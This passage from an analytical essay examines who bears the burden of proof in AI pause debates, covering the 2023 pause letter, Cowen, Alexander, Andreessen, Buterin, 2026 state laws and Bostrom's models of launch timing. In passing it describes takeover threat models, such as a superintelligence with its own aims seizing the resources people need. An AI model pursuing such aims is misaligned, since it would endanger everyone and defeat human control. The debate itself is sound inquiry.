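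In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated More, Natasha Vita-More and the researcher Anders Sandberg, all of whom had been active on the Extropians' list in its early days. According to Stellar Moments, he gave them his own explanation of the disagreement: "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences."

Transhumanists also disagreed about what to count as a disaster. Max More argued that everyone alive is dying of ageing, which AI might cure, and that only an authoritarian world government could stop AI everywhere, which would itself threaten human freedom. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb data centres in a country that broke it. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by a writer who declares himself firmly pro-AI, reports that Yudkowsky would call this a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional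 war. Two people could agree on every probability here and still disagree about whether to accept such a war.

This is also a small group, hand-picked from people who wrote a great deal about themselves, and almost none of them began with a dislike of new technology. Height explains little about who scores most in a professional basketball league because nearly all the players are tall, but it matters a good deal for getting into the league. Similarly, temperament could be a poor guide to which transhumanists turned against AI and still explain much of the difference between halt advocates and accelerationists among the public.

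## Who has to prove what about AI: arguments and rules, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was the open letter that Yudkowsky found too weak and More opposed. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers to human survival, published it on 22 March 2023, and 31,810 people signed. They called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already for sale.

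The letter contains three standards of proof that don't match. It says powerful systems should be built only when there is good reason to be confident that their effects will be positive and their risks manageable, with more confidence required for systems that could have larger effects. It also says new rules should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In support, a footnote cites principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but these require only that AI not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Most people find the risks of cars reasonable, so cars meet the OECD's standard, but they would fail the reasonable-doubt standard if "safe" meant that they never hurt anyone. In criminal trials, that standard protects the accused from the prosecution, whereas the letter would use it to make developers prove that their systems are safe.

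The sliding standard is the part of the letter that an opponent could most easily accept. Under the threshold rule, a larger possible harm lowers the probability at which people should restrict a technology, however they weigh the two errors. So an accelerationist can agree that the required confidence should rise with the stakes and still deny that the stakes are as high as the letter suggests. But the letter also requires developers to establish that confidence, and accelerationists have no reason to accept that requirement.

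Most of the signatories' reasons are about AI. They say that laboratories are racing to build systems that nobody, including the builders, can understand, predict or reliably control. They point to things that societies have already held back, such as human cloning and research that makes viruses more dangerous. These precedents show that a pause is possible, but not that AI should be held back too. The signatories also object that "unelected tech leaders" are deciding for everyone, and that objection would still be fair if AI were perfectly safe.

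The letter does not make clear what would happen if the safety rules were unfinished after six months. If developers could resume anyway, they would have had to prove nothing. Otherwise, the pause would have continued until somebody met the standard, making six months only the minimum.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued that spring for allowing AI because nobody can predict what it will do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

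1. Nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would eventually bring, and nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI.
2. Every specific future is therefore unlikely, including one in which AI kills everyone.
3. Americans have lived through an unusually stable period, with little radical technological change, and it is ending whatever they do. They cannot choose to keep things as they are.
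4. AI offers immense benefits and may help against other threats to humanity. If Americans wait, they may get a Chinese version instead.
5. So they should "take the plunge".

Cowen doesn't want to answer predictions of extinction on their own terms, because he thinks arguing about them creates an illusion that the future is predictable. He says destruction is easier to describe than the ways a society might hold together, so people get gloomier the longer they talk about it. He still supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it. The burden of proof is more explicit in the episode description in Cowen (2023), *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, which reports his view that the worriers "need to make a more convincing case" and are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain.

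Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to the essay in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is reasoning that everything will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. Alexander put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, so he thought humanity would probably survive, but he considered Cowen's argument bad either way. He tried three versions of the argument and had trouble finding a good one.

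Cowen may mean that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so people need strong evidence before expecting AI to do so. Alexander answers by imagining an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody has a record of how often such ships turn out to be deadly, and he says the same is true of AI that outperforms humans. People can pick a comparison to suit either side. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But a more intelligent species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times in human evolution, which suggests a risk near 100%.

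Or perhaps extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, the other 99 of them harmless, and so has a 1% chance. That figure depends entirely on how someone divides up the possibilities, not on any fact about the ship. If they split each harmless outcome into two versions, the chance falls to 1 in 199, or about 0.5%. If they instead keep the 99 harmless outcomes and list 99 ways for the aliens to kill everyone, it rises to 50%.

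The remaining version treats anything unproven as impossible. Alexander compares it to the doctors who said in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. They assumed by default that it did not, then treated that assumption as a finding.

Alexander is right that ignorance does not support a low estimate. But his own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, also makes the answer depend on how people divide the possibilities. Three rival statements would each get 50%, for a total of 150%. He does not need this rule for his estimate of 33%, which he says comes from thinking about the question at length.

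His reply also doesn't address the third and fourth steps of Cowen's argument, which are the stronger ones. If the world will be dangerous with or without AI, people should compare the two dangers. As an invented example, suppose that other threats give humanity a 10% chance of ruin this century, and that AI would cut this to 5% but add its own risk of ruin. Building AI would then lower the total risk if AI's own risk were below about 5.3%. If AI's own risk were 1%, the total would fall to about 6%, but at Alexander's 33% it would rise to about 36%. So Cowen needs at least a rough estimate of how dangerous AI is, but "radical agnosticism" means refusing to give one.

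He also makes several forecasts himself. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, thinks it may prolong American dominance and rules out international cooperation. Some of these forecasts are about the near future, which he says people can predict imperfectly, but a halt advocate could defend near-term forecasts of harm in the same way. He ends by asking what kind of civilisation would turn away from more intelligence, which seems to express a preference for boldness more than a belief about AI.

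### Warnings that have not come true

Accelerationists often point out that people have warned about every new generation of AI and that nothing terrible has happened. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander answers with a story about a patient taking an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 milligrams because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had predicted only that some dose would kill and that nobody knew which.

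Alexander thinks AI is similar. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for the largest models, said people worried about AI had already been wrong about smaller models. Alexander replies that it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists, so it makes sense to keep checking even if the first few checks find nothing.

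He uses the war in Ukraine as an example of how little a few safe steps should change people's minds. Under one theory, each new weapon sent to Ukraine carries a 2% chance of a Russian nuclear strike, and under the other the chance is zero. Someone who considers the theories equally likely at first, then sees three deliveries pass without a strike, should still give the first theory a probability of about 48.5%.

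Each safe generation of AI is still some evidence against the danger. Suppose that one theory gives each new generation a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and another gives it none. Someone who began by thinking the two theories equally likely should, after ten safe generations, give the first about a 37% chance of being right. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 90% each time would deserve almost no trust after three safe generations. Alexander accepts this and gives the example of a woman who predicts a dictatorship before every election. Her warnings lose their value because the danger does not grow from one election to the next the way a drug's danger grows with its dose.

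The argument therefore assumes that AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Most people would grant this for hacking, but hacking falls short of ruin. An accelerationist can accept that some future system will do serious damage and still expect people to recover, or defences to improve just as fast. Alexander's reasoning shows that past safety does not prove future safety, but it gives no reason to think that some level of capability would be fatal.

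### Andreessen against the precautionary principle

The most direct accelerationist attack on the precautionary principle is in Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He lists the principle among the "enemies" of progress, calls it "deeply immoral" and says it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. He also claims that its inventors meant it to stop nuclear power, but West German lawmakers developed it to deal with pollution, although opponents of nuclear power did use it later.

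Andreessen's charge about fire, like the objections of More and Sunstein, works against a rule that forbids anything not proved harmless but has little force against the Rio Declaration. He doesn't distinguish between versions of the precautionary principle. He also lists "existential risk" among the ideas behind what he calls a six-decade campaign to demoralise society, but doesn't say how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is or why.

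Marc Andreessen believes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and military accidents. He calls such deaths "a form of murder" when people prevent the AI that would have saved the victims. This is a strong precautionary principle applied to restrictions on AI. Under it, a restriction is wrong because of the harm it might do, whatever harm it might prevent. By the same reasoning, a death caused by AI that someone could have delayed would also be a form of murder, so the rule forbids both choices. Sunstein's paralysis argument applies to this rule as it does to the Wingspread statement.

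Of all the texts from 2023, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" gives the best evidence of a preference that covers technology in general. Andreessen writes that more technology can solve any material problem, and "We believe in risk, in leaps into the unknown." The first is a belief and the second sounds like temperament, but they are hard to separate, because someone who is sure that technology will repair its own damage expects little lasting harm from taking risks.

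### Buterin's exception for AI

Vitalik Buterin answered the manifesto a month later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He begins by agreeing with Andreessen. Life expectancy rose so much over the past century that the world wars and the great famines appear only as dips on a chart, and he thinks delaying progress by even a decade does enormous harm. He considers the US Food and Drug Administration far too slow. Arguments for slowing technology make him "very uneasy", and he says he departs from enthusiasm for progress "with a heavy heart".

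Buterin makes an exception for AI because he sees it as a new type of mind that could overtake humans. He compares its arrival to events much rarer than new inventions, such as humans surpassing monkeys or the origin of life. People who dismiss the danger, he says, group AI with the wheel, the printing press and social media, where the pessimists have always turned out wrong on balance. He adds that a pandemic or a nuclear war would leave survivors somewhere, but a hostile superintelligence might not.

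Alexander's problem of choosing a comparison arises here too, and some writers choose the other class. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform society over decades, that people and organisations will keep control of it, and that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. It also argues that this view leads to fundamentally different safeguards. Someone who holds it can want strict rules for AI in hospitals but see no point in banning superintelligence. People with the same values could therefore disagree about the ban because they put AI in different classes.

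Buterin also argues that correcting the harms of progress takes deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty, and the air in many cities is cleaner because people worked to clean it. He therefore wants to choose which technologies to speed up, and to prioritise those that make it easier to protect people over those that make it easier to attack them. He calls this "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential and "acc" for acceleration. His examples include air filters and ultraviolet lamps against airborne disease, faster vaccines, more secure computers, and tools that help people spot scams.

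Under such a rule, whether innovators or restricters bear the burden of proof depends on the kind of technology someone wants to build, and somebody has to decide which kind it is. Buterin admits that this sorting is imperfect. Nuclear weapons favour attack while nuclear power is neutral, and the same tool may play different roles at different times. A program that finds flaws in software, for example, helps whoever runs it first.

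He is also wary of those who would impose the restrictions. In nine social media polls, he asked whether people would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. Most respondents chose the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, but the polls separate delaying a technology from giving a few people control of it. Regulation often combines the two, as when a licence holds a technology back for most people but gives it to a few, so someone could want the delay and still fear the people who get the licence.

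Buterin concedes that defensive technology does not solve the problem of superintelligence. He thinks somebody will eventually build superintelligence unless there is a world government powerful enough to police every small group. He hopes people will merge with AI step by step, first through tools that leave humans in charge and later through devices connected to the brain. That plan carries risks too, and he gives little evidence that it would be ready in time.

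Vitalik Buterin's views on slowing down AI have stayed between the two camps. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders called for a halt to AI data centres. Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (2026) reports that Buterin objected that limits on large installations could hurt small decentralised ones, and thought controlling computing power by 90% to 99% would be better than a complete halt. A month later, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the accelerationist movement, about whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

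### Agreeing about the danger, disagreeing about a pause

Halt advocates and their opponents sometimes agree about how dangerous AI is. In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, held a debate on pausing AI. Most participants took the risk of catastrophe seriously but still disagreed about whether to pause.

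Nora Belrose opened *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* by asking readers to grant that supporters of a moratorium bear the burden of proof, since governments do not pause most new technologies. Someone who thinks AI is unlike most new technologies has no reason to grant this. But Belrose didn't need it, because she went on to argue that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely, and even a very cautious person who accepted that would oppose one. She expected that researchers would have to test their safety methods on weak models, and that progress might then come in a sudden jump that concentrated power in a few systems. Some of the work would also move underground or to countries with looser rules.

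Matthew Barnett feared instead that a pause might never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he argued that an indefinite halt could require a dangerously powerful world authority and hold back progress in other fields. Alexander, who summarised the debate, described another option, which he called a "surgical pause". Its supporters would pause only when AI was close to being dangerous, because researchers would then have more capable models to study and would learn more from each month of the pause. It is hard to know when that point has come. Supporters of a surgical pause accept the option-value case for waiting and disagree only about when waiting teaches people the most.

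Commenters on *The Technology Bucket Error*, another post on the forum, disagreed about whether technology's usual good record applies to AI. One accepted that a person could put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, expect wonderful things in the other 90%, and still believe that technology is generally good. But the same commenter thought 10% was far too high to accept because the stakes were so large and changing course would be so hard, and neither reason depends on that belief.

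### From a pause to a prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is much shorter than the pause letter and goes further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably". According to the Future of Life Institute, 134,015 people have signed it.

The consensus condition places a heavy burden of proof on developers. A developer who convinced most experts might still fail if a large minority disagreed, and the text does not define "broad". The European Commission had allowed a credible minority of scientists to justify a precaution, but under this condition such a minority might be enough to keep one in place permanently.

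The prohibition also covers development, so Holm and Harris's objection about discovery applies to it. Scientists can reach a consensus while the ban lasts if they can learn how to control superintelligence by studying weaker systems. But if they can learn this only by building a superintelligence, they can never meet the condition, and the statement amounts to a permanent ban. A signatory could reply that a permanent ban is then the right result, since nobody should run an experiment that might kill everyone to find out whether it will.

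Public buy-in is a matter of consent. Even if every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe, the signatories would keep it forbidden until the public wanted it. This condition answers Elliott's question about who has to take the risks, but it applies only to building the technology. An accelerationist could ask why the ban does not also need strong public support, since a patient who might have lived with the technology's help has not consented to the ban either.

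Other halt advocates rely much less on a rule about proof. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) and Nate Soares, its president, argue that developers grow AI by training it and do not choose the aims it ends up with. They argue that a superintelligence with its own aims would take the resources people need to live, and that its makers would get no second attempt. They want an international agreement to stop. Anyone who accepts their premises will want such an agreement at almost any error weight, without needing Gardiner's conditions.

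Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, and three colleagues proposed a fixed period instead. *A Narrow Path* (2024) sets out measures intended to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, while governments create institutions that could handle it. The end of a fixed period is easier to verify than a consensus, but it may come before anyone has learned how to make the technology safe.

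### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of one of the leading AI companies, asked his own industry to slow the improvement of its models so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He asked for this even though he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago.

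Amodei says two things convinced him, and the first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called this growth a "warning sign". Earlier in 2026 he had written that even slowing AI substantially was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back. His position on slowing down changed within months because, he says, the facts changed, but he still opposes a halt.

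Others in the field made similar calls to Amodei's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had left the industry days before and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) also describes leaders of some of the world's largest AI companies joining the call.

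Anthropic committed itself to less than the headlines suggested. Its plan has three steps, and only the first binds the company, according to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026). In that step, Anthropic will give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, a desk, an access badge and a laptop inside its building. The other two steps are requests to everyone else. Vonk compares Amodei to a baker who warns people about his own bread, and a sceptic could add that a leading company loses least if all its rivals slow down together. That is a reason to check the claims about speed, which outside evaluators with real access could do.

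In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. This is a fair criticism of the threshold rule, which treats p as given. If careless development carried a 20% risk and careful development 2%, someone with a threshold of 10% should allow the careful kind and forbid the careless kind, so any single verdict on "AI" would be wrong. But the argument depends on careful development being safe enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

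The second essay also proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz lists risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the pacing of the most advanced models. The first three would make companies produce evidence. The speed limit and the pacing would slow the technology without stopping it.

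| Text | What should happen with AI | What would change that | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Developers stop at the level of GPT-4 | At least six months and new safety rules | Claims about AI and a general standard of proof |
| Cowen, 2023 | Development goes ahead | A more convincing case for ruin | A general view of unpredictable technologies, and forecasts about rivals |
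| Andreessen, 2023 | Development goes ahead at full speed | He names nothing | A general view of technology |
| Buterin, 2023 | Defensive technology comes first | Evidence about whether a technology helps attackers or defenders | A claim that AI is an exception |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Nobody develops superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | A demand for proof and consent |
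| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Nobody develops superintelligence | Knowledge of how to control it | Claims about AI |
| Amodei, 2026 | Development goes ahead more slowly | Progress in preventing the risks | Claims about AI |

Amodei has also applied different standards of proof to a company and to a law. In an essay from earlier in 2026, he wrote that a credible risk was enough for Anthropic to accept significant burdens itself. He wanted more care before regulating, because a law also burdens many other people, and a badly written one may waste their time without making anyone safer. This resembles More's argument that those who use force should justify it. A halt advocate can give the same answer to both, that AI builders impose a risk on everyone else.

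### What the law asks developers to show

American lawmakers have mostly avoided choosing between these defaults. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news site The Paypers, describes laws in three states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit the most serious risks. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish a framework, but they have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

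Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Rule | What developers must supply | Does release wait for proof of safety? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published framework and incident reports within 15 days | No |
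| New York, RAISE Act | A published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, and independent audits from 2028 | No |
| US framework of June 2026 | Early access for the government, which companies may refuse on paper | Not on paper, though officials have held models back |

The state laws split the burden of proof. Developers must supply information, as the precautionary principle would require, but they may still release a model if that information leaves the danger uncertain, as More would want. Disclosure and audits therefore don't fully fit either principle. More could object that the duties cost money before anyone has shown harm, and a halt advocate could object that a company may publish an alarming framework and carry on.

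Supporters of both principles could still find such laws useful. Max More wants people who propose restrictions to prove their case, which they can hardly do if the companies hold all the evidence. Incident reports and audits also weaken the incentive Arcuri described for companies to avoid studying their own products, provided the auditors know what to look for. But a report due within 72 hours of an incident is no help if the incident kills everyone, so these laws can protect people from such a catastrophe only if smaller failures come first and give warning.

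The federal government has been less open about its standard. An executive order of June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the government is in practice running a licensing system.

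If that is right, the default for the most advanced models has moved some way towards restraint, though no statute requires it. A drug company knows roughly what trials it must run, but an AI company that has to satisfy officials without a published test cannot know how much evidence would be enough. The public cannot tell which risks the officials are weighing. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Such a system fails the open-values test whether it favours release or restraint, because neither an accelerationist nor a halt advocate can see which judgement to dispute.

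### Does international law already require precaution?

Some lawyers think that governments have less freedom to choose a default than these rules suggest. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to regulate the danger of extinction by AI. Its reasoning has three main steps:

1. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so states may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay when the harm could be serious and irreversible.
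2. Human rights law requires states to protect the right to life, including against foreseeable threats from private companies.
3. Enough experts consider extinction by AI possible for the threat to count, even though others disagree.

States must therefore act before the evidence is complete. This argument doesn't require a high probability of ruin, and it gives governments that have ratified the human rights treaties a reason to listen even if they dislike precaution.

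The first step is the most doubtful. In the 1998 beef hormones dispute, the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become part of general international law. In 2011 judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend in that direction, but their case concerned seabed mining. States have accepted precaution mainly in treaties on the environment and health, and an accelerationist can argue that nobody has agreed to extend it to software. The third step needs a test for how plausible a threat has to be. Gardiner's critics asked for one and did not get a precise answer.

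The right to life can also support the case against halting AI. If AI could cure diseases as quickly as Amodei hopes, a state that stops it may be failing patients who would otherwise have lived. A court that took both duties seriously would have to compare the deaths each policy might cause, and the treaties contain no method for doing so.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it establishes a fairly weak duty. States would have to take reasonable measures against the danger, but they could choose which ones. A government might claim that requiring published safety frameworks and audits is enough, and halt advocates would need a further argument that only a prohibition would suffice.

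## Models that put numbers on delay and danger, 2003 to 2026

A burden of proof can be applied without estimating how much is lost by delaying a year or how much danger the delay removes. Several philosophers and economists have put numbers on both, and their models show which number would have to change to reverse the conclusion.

### The cost of delay in *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses by settling space late. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each one, more than ten trillion possible lives would be lost for every second of delay. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ possible lives a second.

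Despite the apparent case for speed, Bostrom concluded that anyone who counts all future lives equally should put reducing the risk of extinction first. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction loses all of it. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point preserves, on average, a hundredth of the total, which is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years".

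The reasoning applies only to temporary delay. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so a ban that was never lifted could be an existential catastrophe too.

The answer changes for someone with a person-affecting view, who has duties mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction in 2003 would have cut an average of about 40 years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom called this a large disaster, but roughly the same size as poverty, hunger and disease. However, some people alive then might live long enough to enjoy a far better future, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. They would benefit only if humanity survived and the technology came before they died of old age. Someone with this view therefore has to weigh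 the risk of extinction against the risk that these people die of old age first, and so has a reason for speed that someone counting all future lives mostly lacks.

### Jones on growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, models an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year it runs, according to Bostrom's summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). A planner who wants to maximise well-being decides how long to run the AI. The best running time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

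Economists call this the curvature of utility and write it as γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At higher values, each doubling adds less than the one before.

A simplified calculation with illustrative numbers shows why γ matters so much. Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. At the start, people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. The planner can switch the AI off at any time, and people keep the wealth they have gained.

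With γ = 1, each year of growth adds about 0.1 to well-being. Well-being starts at 6, so a 1% risk of losing it is an expected loss of 0.06, and the AI is worth running. But people have more to lose as they get richer. Once well-being reaches 10, the expected loss is also 0.1 a year, and the planner should stop. With γ = 2, the gain from growth also shrinks as people get richer, so the planner should stop much sooner.

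| Curvature γ | Years the AI runs | Final consumption, compared with the start | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

Two planners who agree about the growth and the danger can therefore accept total risks of 33% and 2.4%.

Curvature is partly an empirical matter, which economists can estimate from how much insurance people buy or how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. But those choices involve modest sums and small risks, so economists can learn little from them about what a 55-fold rise in consumption would be worth. Using one person's γ to decide whether to risk everybody's life is also a value judgement.

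High curvature makes people unwilling to risk what they have for more wealth, as a cautious temperament would, but it doesn't make them prefer a default. Someone with γ = 3 would be just as unwilling to risk their life for wealth if the danger came from banning a technology.

Bostrom adds that the tolerable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if AI also reduces deaths from ordinary causes. The planner is then weighing lives that AI might end against lives it might save, and extra wealth matters much less.

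### Bostrom on surgery and Russian roulette

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal heart disease, because about 170,000 people die every day without it. Opponents often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom counts only the lives of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

His simplest model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence at once or never to build it. People now have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

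(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If success extended the 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% limit is based on averages. A launch that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the rest 1,400 years would also meet it, because the average would be 42 years. Few people would find that acceptable. Bostrom recognises that most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and in later models he gives extra years a diminishing value, using a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical of health economics research. If each life expectancy is treated as a certain length of life, that curvature lowers the limit only to about 93%, while a curvature of 0.9 lowers it to about 30%.

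Bostrom then lets people wait while research makes AI safer. Let p₀ be the danger today and k the continuous rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 2.5% before a successful launch and m₁ = 0.07% after it. The delay that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The formula gives these delays:

| Share of the remaining danger removed each year | Danger today 20% | Danger today 50% | Danger today 80% |
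|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the middle column, the wait is longest when research makes moderate progress. If research hardly reduces the danger, people die during the wait for little added safety, and if it reduces the danger very fast, a short wait brings most of the benefit.

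In Bostrom's model, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, and expecting life after superintelligence to be much better shortens it. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

His most detailed models divide the wait before launch into two stages. In the first, no one has a system capable enough to launch, and researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, he expects rapid progress on safety, because they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. After a year or so, that progress slows. In many of his scenarios it is therefore best to reach the second stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal the danger,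 the best policy is to launch when the results are good and keep working when they are bad, instead of fixing a date.

This resembles the surgical pause that Alexander described in 2023, and it is just as hard to time. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong, including secret development, a shift to military projects and a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

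### Critics of the timing paper

Several commenters on the LessWrong page for *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that the person-affecting premise already determines the answer. One wrote that if humanity should gamble almost anything on immortality for the present generation, and only AI can provide it, then of course humanity should gamble on AI. This criticism is too strong for the whole paper, since the same premise implies that people should wait for years when the danger is high. But it is a fair criticism of the 97% figure, which few people would reach if they counted future generations.

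Bostrom replied that he does not consider the premise the whole truth about ethics, and that he wanted to work out what follows from one part of a more complicated view. He also argued that governments care far more about living citizens than about possible people in the distant future. His critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, and that distinction seems right.

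The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation leaves out what living people want. Many want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and even a person-affecting view can include these wishes because existing people hold them. Bostrom said that concern for children favours delay, while concern for ageing parents favours speed. No similar concern offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

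Another commenter pointed out that some possible outcomes are worse than dying, because a few powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. In the simplest model, if failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after success would be good, the limit would fall from 97% to about 49%.

Others thought medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify waiting longer, and models a steep fall in ordinary deaths as a separate scenario. His critics wanted him to estimate how likely that scenario is and include the estimate in the main results.

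In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom advised readers of the paper's online version not to fixate on the specific numbers.

Bostrom found in 2003 that safety matters far more than speed when all future lives count, and in 2026 that fairly short delays are often best when only living people do. The results differ because he changed whose lives he counted. Temperament would be hard to use as an explanation, since the same philosopher wrote both papers.

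### When a year of waiting pays

A simpler calculation isolates the trade between delay and danger for people alive now. Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence today would kill everyone, d the yearly death rate, and r the amount by which a year of safety work would lower p. With a launch today, a person lives to benefit with probability 1 − p. If everyone waits a year, that person must first survive the year and then the launch, which has a probability of (1 − d)(1 − p + r). Waiting is better when

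(1 − d)(1 − p + r) > 1 − p,

which simplifies to

r > d(1 − p)/(1 − d).

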